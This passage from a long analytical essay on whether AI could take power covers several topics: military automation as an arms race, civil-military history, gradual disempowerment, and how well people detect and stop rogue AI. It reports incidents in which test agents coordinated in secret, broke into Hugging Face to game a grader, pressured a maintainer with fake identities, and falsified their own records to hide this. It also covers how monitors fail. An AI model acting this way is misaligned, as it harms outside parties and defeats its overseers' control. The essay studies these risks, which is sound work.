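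China's government has long been strict with its technology companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Ma later gave up control of the company. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have also barred companies from offering the public any AI that generates calls to overthrow the state, and have required many of these companies to pass a security assessment. These rules are a little closer to premise 3 than the American dispute is, because they treat what an AI produces as a possible political threat, whether or not its makers intended it.

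Anthropic and the Trump administration also clashed in June 2026 over the company's Fable 5 model, and had to negotiate before Anthropic could restore access to it. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that they resolved the dispute on 30 June. The quick settlement suggests that the government wants influence over advanced AI more than it wants to ruin the people who make it.

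Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. These proposals concern what AI systems can do, and not only who gives them orders, so they fit premise 3 better than a dispute over contract terms does. But none is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

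Smith finds the delay alarming. He asks why a government that won't let people own tanks lets almost anyone use AI agents that may soon be more dangerous. Part of his answer is that agents, like cars, are too useful to keep from the public. But he suspects the main reason is that nobody has yet used one for a terrible attack, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001. If he is right, governments have the motive premise 3 describes but may not act on it until after a disaster.

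### Whether a company could outgrow the state

A company might become too strong for its government before the government decides to act. Smith doesn't explain how his warlords would get through this period.

An AI company trying to seize power would need more than a very capable AI, because it depends on its government for electricity, land and the enforcement of its contracts. Its staff could refuse to take part or tell the press, and police could quickly arrest its executives. It would also have to be far ahead of its competitors, because the government could turn to them for its own AI, as the Pentagon did. As long as several companies have models of similar strength, none looks able to seize power alone. The danger would be greater if one company used AI to speed up its own research, pulled well ahead and kept its best model secret.

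The British East India Company did command an army. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey, partly by making a deal with one of his commanders, who kept his troops out of the fighting. By the early nineteenth century it governed much of India and had more soldiers than the British army. A company can therefore overpower a state, but this one never overpowered Britain, where it had its headquarters, shareholders and legal right to trade. When it needed a government loan in the 1770s, Parliament used the opportunity to regulate it. In 1858, after a large rebellion in India, the Crown took over its territories and army.

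This mostly supports the force argument, at least for the state where a company is based. The argument is weaker for countries that only use the company's products, since they have no executives to arrest and no data centres to seize.

But governments may have less time to regulate AI than Parliament had to regulate the East India Company. Parliament passed its first law to regulate the company's rule in India 16 years after Plassey, and could wait that long because armies and trade grew slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. If events moved ten times faster, 16 years would become about 19 months. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after Congress passed it, and Congress has not yet voted on it.

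The East India Company also protected itself by gentler means, through political influence. Men who had made fortunes in India bought seats in the House of Commons, and many politicians owned the company's shares. They didn't want or need to overthrow the British state because they were helping to run it.

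## Whether competition leads people to hand force to AI

Governments fear other governments at least as much as they fear companies. A state that wants to keep its power has a reason to put AI in its weapons and headquarters if that would help it win a war, or if a rival might do it first. The wish to keep power, which is a protection against AI in premise 3 of the force argument, may therefore lead each state to hand AI the force that was supposed to protect it.

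### Why both sides might automate

Suppose that two rival states each choose between automating their armed forces and keeping people in charge of them. A state that automates alone gains an advantage worth *a*, and its rival becomes vulnerable and loses *v*. If both automate, these effects cancel out. Any state that automates also runs a risk, which costs it *r*, of losing control of its own forces. If *a* and *v* are both 5 and *r* is 2, the payoffs are as follows, with the first state's payoff given first:

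| | Second state keeps people | Second state automates |
|---|---|---|
| **First state keeps people** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **First state automates** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If the second state keeps people, the first does better by automating, because it gets 3 instead of 0. If the second state automates, the first still does better by automating, because it gets −2 instead of −5. The same reasoning applies to the second state, so both automate and get −2, although both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever *a* and *v* are both larger than *r*.

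Each state has already counted the danger that its own automated army poses to itself. But a runaway army might also hurt the other state, and neither state has a reason to count that harm. If it lowers the other state's payoff by a further 4, both end up with −6. Both still automate, because keeping its own soldiers would not protect a state from its rival's machines.

If the advantage of automating alone is worth only 1, the outcome depends on trust. A state that automates alone then gets −1, so it would rather keep people as long as it expects its rival to do the same. If it expects its rival to automate, it will automate too, to avoid losing 5. American policy seems closer to this version. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that senior defence officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop such weapons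 if its competitors do.

States often misjudge their rivals. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande urge the United States to start experimenting because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Earlier in the paper, they write that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. A government that believed Russia was already fielding such systems would have much more reason to hurry than one that believed nobody was.

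The advantage may also be short-lived. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against giving up safety rules to win a race with China, since the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The paper is about regulation in general, but the point applies to armies too. If rivals catch up within months, *a* and *v* shrink while *r* remains. This won't reassure a government that expects a war soon, because a lead of a few months might be enough to win it.

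### How far armies have automated

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. It sorts weapons by what the human operator does:

- **In the loop:** the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, as some guided missiles do.
- **On the loop:** the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it.
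- **Out of the loop:** once someone activates the weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

The directive allows all three, as long as commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government calls "appropriate" a flexible term. Nobody has to approve each shot if a person has decided where, when and why to use the weapon. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive doesn't require this, though it may be what the military does in practice.

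On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum also orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that the systems they use are steerable and controllable.

Five days later a Senate committee approved a draft law with more detailed requirements, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would require that operators be able to intervene or shut a system down, that the system record how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon log failures and near misses. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize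 uses" of the technology. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

The Pentagon's spending and organisation for autonomous warfare have moved faster than the law. It set up a group for autonomous warfare in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, then asked Congress for about $54 billion for it in the 2027 fiscal year, or 240 times as much. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

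In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. People still fly most of them, and one small attack drone typically needs three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Both armies have reason to automate because they are short of people and the enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine.

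Armies also use AI to decide what to attack. Ukraine's Delta system combines information from drones, satellites, microphones and civilians' reports into a shared picture of the battlefield. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven, its system for intelligence and targeting, a permanent programme. A person can still approve each target. But critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI may select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

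### Firing a weapon and commanding an army

Freedom to fire without human approval would not be enough for an AI to rule. Landmines already kill without anyone's approval, but they have no influence over whom the army obeys, and an AI would need that influence.

Suppose a president and a general each claim to be in charge and send orders to the same drone force. If people operate the drones, they have to decide whom to believe. But if software checks every order and passes on only those it accepts as genuine, the software settles the dispute. It has this power even if it never fires a shot, so requiring a human to approve each strike would not limit that power.

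The incentives also differ, much as Drexler expected when he predicted that people would hand tactical decisions to AI but keep strategic ones. In the game, *a* is large for letting AI fire weapons and small for letting it settle who is in command, because a country gains little in battle by letting software decide who its lawful president is. The risk *r* is probably small for firing and large for command. Competition should therefore push states toward autonomous weapons much harder than toward autonomous rulers.

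The difficulty is the large amount of work between the two. Someone has to decide which unit gets the ammunition, which reports reach the general, and which of a thousand drones goes where. Speed matters in all these decisions, and whoever makes them has a great deal of influence over the army. CSIS' Bondar and Mande argue that the Pentagon should treat software that selects targets and directs drones as a weapon in its own right, since the decision to kill is increasingly made there. The existing directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, or to cyber operations.

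A general who can overrule such software still commands the army, but he may lose that command in practice if none of his staff remembers how to run a campaign without the software, much as the company in the earlier example could no longer order its supplies by hand. The Senate's draft law would require the Pentagon to study whether AI is eroding soldiers' essential skills.

### Armed servants

States had to trust armed agents long before they had computers. The political scientist Peter Feaver described the basic problem in *The Civil-Military Problematique* (1996). People create an army because they fear enemies, but an army strong enough to protect them could also rule them, and a weak one may lose a war.

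In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver treated politicians as a principal and soldiers as their agent. Soldiers know more about their work than the politicians who direct them. They may do what they would be asked to do if the politicians could see everything, which Feaver calls working, or something else, which he calls shirking. Shirking is seldom as dramatic as a coup. Officers may delay, leak plans to the press or exaggerate the cost of a war they dislike. Feaver expects more shirking when soldiers and politicians want different things, when politicians can't easily see what soldiers are doing, and when punishment is unlikely. The same three conditions matter for an AI system, where wanting something different from the people who direct it is a form of misalignment.

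The Mamluks of Egypt are a warning to anyone who hopes to solve this problem by making servants loyal. In the 1240s the sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of enslaved boys, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. He had them converted to Islam, trained as cavalry and eventually freed. They depended heavily on him because they owed him their careers and had no family or local allies in Egypt.

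Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was invading Egypt. The Mamluks helped defeat it at Mansura the following February. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne and began to promote his own followers over his father's. In May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

The training had worked in that the Mamluks fought superbly and were apparently loyal to al-Salih. But they were loyal to him because he had bought and freed them, and he couldn't pass that loyalty on to his son. An AI trained to obey a particular leader might cause the same trouble when someone else takes office. The Mamluks also show that success in battle is poor evidence of obedience afterwards, since they murdered the son only three months after their victory.

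Most armies, however, obey civilians most of the time, including many that could easily overthrow them. India and Pakistan both inherited their armies from British India in 1947, with similar training and weapons. Pakistan's generals seized power in 1958, 1977 and 1999, while India's never have. In *Army and Nation* (2015), the political scientist Steven Wilkinson attributes this partly to India's precautions. India abolished the post of a single commander-in-chief, balanced senior appointments between regions and groups, and built up large armed police forces outside the army. It also had a stronger governing party than Pakistan did. Since the two armies started out alike, the difference came from how each country organised and governed its army.

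Some of what keeps armies obedient would also work on machines:

| What keeps soldiers obedient | Would it work on an AI? |
|---|---|
| Pay, promotion and fear of prison | Only if the AI wants something that people can grant or take away |
| Belief that civilians have the right to rule | Perhaps, if training can produce it and people can check that it has |
| Separate forces that can oppose each other | Partly, if the forces use different models |
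| Inspection and audit | Records are easier to keep, but reasons may be harder to understand |
| Doubt about whether others would join a coup | Probably less well, if the forces run on copies of one model |
| Dependence on civilians for supplies | Yes, while people run the power stations and factories |

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that coups succeed when plotters convince the rest of the army that they are going to win. An officer who rebels alone will probably be shot, so each waits to see what the others do. Copies of one AI model may have less need to wait, since each can predict the others' decisions by considering its own. India's precautions suggest buying AI from several developers and giving no single system control of both the weapons and the communications.

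AI models have one advantage over colonels, because a government can put a model through thousands of simulated coups before giving it any weapons, and can retrain it if it joins one. The tests are less informative if the model can tell that they are tests.

### Losing influence without a revolt

The Mamluks knew that they were seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how people could lose it without anyone doing so. Its argument has six steps:

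1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and shopping, and also because none of them can function without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
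5. The damage spreads, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical research suggesting that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A government that can live on oil revenue depends less on its citizens and tends to listen to them less. A state that taxed AI companies and automated its police and army would need its citizens even less, and its forces would no longer include people who might refuse an order.

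States would have a reason to replace human officials and soldiers with AI even if their leaders disliked the outcome, because a country that relied on people might fall behind one that didn't. This extends the automation game from the army to the whole government. It could happen even if the AI systems always did exactly what their users asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI and share out the money, would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

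The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced by the paper. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he asked whether humans had ever been in control, and why AI would not be spread among many human owners who could check each other. The first question is fair, since nobody steers the world economy now. But people can influence a system without controlling it, and the paper predicts that they will lose that influence.

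*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in these gradual scenarios and notes that they share the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people slowly lose influence. A war, a financial crash or an angry electorate could interrupt this process. Slow change gives people more chances to react than a sudden takeover, but it may also give them less reason to react.

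Other critics point out that people would have excellent advisers. If AI systems really served their users, anyone could ask one whether humanity was losing its influence and what to do about it. That would help more with problems people have failed to notice than with problems like an arms race, which everyone can see but nobody can solve alone. A president might receive honest advice that he should automate even though automation is dangerous for both countries.

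Some people expect one part of society to keep another in check, with governments restraining companies or voters restraining governments. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit calls this a shell game. Each answer sounds reasonable on its own, but relies on an institution that is also coming to need people less.

Norway is a reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable. It was already a well-established democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions can evidently outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway is not a full test of the argument. No country is likely to provide one by 2036 if AI still depends on human workers then.

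### Why a dictator may be easier to capture

In *Nexus* (2024), Yuval Noah Harari argues that an AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy, because it would need to manipulate only one person. He imagines a security system that wakes a dictator at four in the morning. It has calculated that the defence minister is planning a coup, and it asks permission to kill the minister with a drone. If the dictator refuses and the system is right, he may be dead by evening. If he always agrees, the system can use him to remove anyone who threatens it.

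Harari argues that in a democracy, an AI that learned to manipulate the president would still have to deal with the legislature, the courts, regional governments and the press. His example for dictatorship is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who retired to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control much of what reached him. For several years Sejanus was close to being the real ruler of Rome.

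In AD 31 Tiberius had Sejanus arrested and executed. According to the historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law had sent him a warning by a trusted slave, and that one independent source was enough. A dictator could similarly protect himself by keeping human informants or a second AI from a different developer. But if they contradicted the first AI, he would still have to decide which to believe.

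Dictators may also have more reason than elected leaders to automate. They fear their own generals, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if they can be controlled, do not build their own power bases. However, Harari's contrast is weaker where democracies concentrate power. The American president can order a nuclear strike without asking Congress or a court, and the press would learn of it too late to stop it.

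### Unreliable weapons and shared limits

Commanders have their own reasons for caution, since a weapon that hits the wrong target can kill their troops or start a war they don't want. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries were operating largely automatically, and a Pentagon advisory board later recommended giving their operators more control.

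Tests of language models have given commanders further reason for concern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five models played national leaders in a simulated conflict. All five escalated it, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in violent or nuclear attacks. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. No competent officer would hand a model real weapons after seeing such results, even though those models are old now and a simulation isn't a war.

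The digital rights group EFF concludes that people should not give computers the ability to launch devastating weapons: "We could just not." A state can refuse on its own, and several have promised to do so for nuclear launches. With ordinary weapons, refusing puts a state at a disadvantage if its enemy doesn't refuse too.

Commanders who are cautious about AI weapons because they are unreliable will want them once they work well, but good performance in battle won't reveal a hidden flaw in whom or what the weapons obey. War also weakens caution, since American rules allow officials to waive the review of a new weapon when the need is urgent. According to Liang, the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of its weapons testing office by two-thirds.

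Rivals can do better if they agree on limits. Both states in the game prefer 0 to −2, and they face the choice every year, so each can threaten to automate if the other does. Let *d* be how much a state values next year's payoff compared with this year's. If a state breaks the agreement and its rival discovers this after *k* years, it gains *a* − *r* in each of those years and loses *r* in every year after that. It does better to keep the agreement if

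*dᵏ* ≥ (*a* − *r*) / *a*

With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is 0.6. If cheating is detected within a year, a state will hold back as long as it values next year at least 60% as much as this one. If detection takes three years, the figure rises to 84%. Restraint therefore depends heavily on inspection, and it fails if cheating brings a quick and permanent victory.

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. A 1987 treaty banned one type of Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside, and Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. No instrument can show what a neural network will do, and a software update may be enough to let a drone act without the pilot's approval it needs today. Private companies also lead the development of AI, and the technology changes faster than diplomats negotiate.

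So far, governments have agreed on little. About 30 countries want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but the United States does not support one, and the United Nations talks that began in 2014 proceed by consensus. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for a treaty on AI and see more promise in smaller steps, such as rivals telling each other what kinds of military AI they are developing. Such steps could help considerably if each state would rather keep people in charge and automates only because it expects the other to, though they wouldn't change the payoffs much in a true prisoner's dilemma.

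## Whether people would notice and stop an AI in time

States can hold each other to a treaty only if they catch cheating early, and people who want to stop a dangerous AI have the same problem. Premise 4 of the force argument is that human organisations will see an AI rival coming and stop it. That takes four steps:

1. Somebody detects what the AI is doing.
2. They recognise it as a threat, and not as a bug or a harmless oddity.
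3. The people with authority agree to act, even if acting is expensive.
4. They succeed in stopping the AI before it has done what they fear.

If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four work only 66% of the time. The best evidence on how reliable the steps are comes from two incidents in July 2026, when AI agents under test did things to real organisations that nobody had asked them to do.

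### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, and ran both without many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

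METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated grader worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the task, but they expected the grader to check how they had got it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

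This looks like reward-seeking rather than a wish to rule, though the agents cooperated better than reward-seekers might. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. A few refused to join, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

OpenAI later reconstructed who had noticed what:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
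|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | Too little: in July, the leaders who handled security incidents still didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents that were exchanging messages and probing the network | Staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An internal service had crashed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | They rebuilt it, closed the route they knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July |
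| 13 July | Hugging Face had an intruder in its systems | It cut off the intruder's access |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in | It asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI's staff detected part of the conduct about six weeks before the break-in began on 11 July, but did not recognise what it meant until 20 July. In June they had roughly the right facts but treated them as a quirk of the test. In early July they treated them as a security hole, which they closed without realising that the agents were working together. The day after testing resumed, agents found another way onto the internet. On 17 July the company still thought it might be a victim.

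OpenAI stopped the agents fairly easily once it knew about them, though not instantly. By 23 July staff had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, but six days later they found one more version to shut down. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained passwords to other systems. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

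### The test of Claude Mythos 5

The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking challenge. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. In ten of the attempts, agents went beyond the test and did things to real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 attempts, including nine of those ten.

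In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

As at OpenAI, the agent was apparently just trying to complete its task. In some attempts, faulty instructions had led it to think that no permitted solution existed. But it behaved the same way in other attempts where it had everything it needed.

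The maintainer refused the code. On the morning of 28 July, about three days after the misconduct began, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the margin was narrow in several cases because it had depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

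Detection was the slow step here, and the other three together took an hour. It probably helped that the agent was attacking a stranger's software, which is hard to mistake for a quirk.

### What could fail at each step

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this summer's incidents had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored" (*AI agents went rogue again*). OpenAI already had software that checks its models' written reasoning for misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. When OpenAI later ran the current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

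Some of this takes little effort to fix, but it is harder to know what has already gone unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. One happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. No group of people could read that many, so Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out.

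METR's three investigators had the same difficulty. They had six days at OpenAI to review more than a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on AI to read them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that agents had faked small parts of the record in about 7% of cases. The fakes they saw were obvious tests meant to fool the automated grader, not people, but METR can't rule out that it missed better ones. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than AISI expected.

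People may fail to recognize the danger because AI misconduct is so common. Every model that AISI examined for cheating in its hacking tests had tried to cheat some of the time. Someone who sees agents cheat every day will probably assume the next case is more of the same, and will usually be right.

A model's reasoning can also mislead people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A tired reviewer could easily accept "it thought this was a game" as an explanation.

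OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts deals with this quite cleverly. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they no longer have to recognise a threat before they act. The rule will last only as long as severe alerts are rare, since people who often have to stop expensive work will start finding reasons not to.

Stopping was easy to agree to in both incidents, because it meant losing only some test results and nobody outside OpenAI or AISI had to consent. Even so, the staff on call in June chose to carry on. The committee in the *AI 2027* scenario makes the same choice with far more at stake. If the misbehaving system had been running hospitals or sorting intelligence for an army, its users would also have had a say in whether to stop it. Replacing it could also have taken months. The Pentagon took about seven months to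 replace Claude, even though Anthropic was willing to help.

The last step was easy because the agents ran on computers that their principals controlled. An AI that had copied itself onto rented machines in several countries would be much harder to stop. OpenAI needed until 29 July to find every version of one model family, even though it was searching only its own computers.

### Two readings of the summer

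These incidents make it hard to argue that AI systems do only what people tell them to. Hundreds of agents broke rules they understood, and METR found that they joined the attack while recognising it was outside their task. From 8 to 19 July, the agents were tools only in the sense that OpenAI could have stopped them if it had known.

A supporter of the force argument can accept all of that and point to how the two cases ended. Hugging Face removed the intruders within about two days, OpenAI switched its agents off, a maintainer said no, and the State of California sued. Neither case was a loss of control as defined earlier, because people could and did stop the agents.

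A cautious supporter might add that the defenders don't deserve full credit for stopping the agents at Hugging Face. Many of the agents had already stopped on 12 July when their runs ended, and METR doesn't know why those runs all ended together.

The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same test when they had the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. But the agents hardly tried to hide from people, and they wrote down their plans in more or less readable English. An AI that wanted to rule would have good reason to be more careful, so the summer's events were an easy test of premise 4, which people passed, but late.

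### Attempts that keep coming

An AI that fails once may try again, and so may thousands of others. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
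| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Defences that stop 99% of attempts are not much comfort if attempts are common. How common they are depends on what counts as an attempt. AI agents constantly try to cheat on tests, but no AI is publicly known to have tried to take over a country yet, so nobody can say how often AIs would try that or what share of those attempts defences would stop.

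Attempts are also not independent, and assuming that they are can make the estimated total chance of success too high or too low. Defenders learn from failed attempts. If each failure let them halve the next attempt's chance of success, the total chance over 100 attempts would be only about 2%. If each failure cut the next chance by only a hundredth of its value, the total would still be 47%.

Attackers can also learn. Agents in both incidents picked up what earlier agents had left for them. OpenAI's research model went through part of its training while the first message board was running, and its agents built the next board after staff wiped the old one.

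Suppose there is a 1% chance that all the defences share a flaw that lets every attempt succeed, and that otherwise every attempt fails. Then the chance of any success in 100 attempts is only 1%, much less than the 63% for independent attempts. But if the defences do share the flaw, all 100 attempts succeed at once, and people who could have contained one runaway system may not be able to contain a hundred.

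Two monitors catch fewer attempts if they share a flaw. If each misses one attempt in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if they run on the same model and overlook the same things, both will miss one in ten, and at least one of 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed. This is a good reason not to have a model monitored only by its own copies.

### Models that only their makers can see

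Outsiders can't notice danger in a model they don't know about. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

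OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The summer's incident at Hugging Face supports that last point, since a model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

Employees' fears suggest that people inside the companies are recognising a threat, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June, although those fears don't measure what the models can do. Whether anyone acts on the threat depends on their employers, who have a great deal of money at stake. Governments mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to tell them. After the Hugging Face break-in, executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding details within days, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI did not publish its full technical report until five weeks after it first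 admitted its part.

### Whether small failures prompt action

Safety researchers call small failures that might frighten people into taking precautions *warning shots*, and OpenAI used the phrase for its own.

In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and it no longer grants internet access by default.

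Legal action has come more slowly. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act exempts this kind of testing as research. Congress has passed none of the bills before it.

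California filed its suit nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. That is quick for a government, and the fact that officials acted at all when nobody had died counts in favour of premise 4.

Punishment may discourage disclosure, though, and nearly everything the public knows about these incidents comes from organisations that chose to report on themselves. METR admits that, while writing its report, it considered that a harsh investigation might make companies less willing to invite outsiders in next time. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, which would make disclosure less dependent on companies' goodwill.

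Warnings also come mostly from systems that are bad at hiding their misconduct. Developers who train away each kind of misconduct they catch may end up with well-behaved models, or with models that misbehave only in ways the developers don't catch. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), Ritika Verma makes the related complaint that the companies tightened containment quickly after the summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what the models can do.

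The nuclear industry had a warning of this sort in September 1977. A valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so it wasn't damaged. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned in a memo that the same mistake at another plant could be far more serious, but the company didn't pass the warning on to its other customers in time. In March 1979 the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor's core melted. Regulators and the industry then overhauled how they trained operators and shared reports of near misses.

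The reactors had hardly changed in those 18 months. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, then 18 months after the break-in at Hugging Face, agents will be able to finish tasks about 32 times as long as they could at the time of the break-in.

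## Who rules if AI stays a tool

If people learn from each failure in time and no AI escapes their control for long, AI remains a tool, as the force argument predicts, and serves whoever commands it. Thompson and Smith both expect states to insist on being in command. Leaders have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, but they would depend on them much less if AI could do the same work.

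### Why a coup needs company

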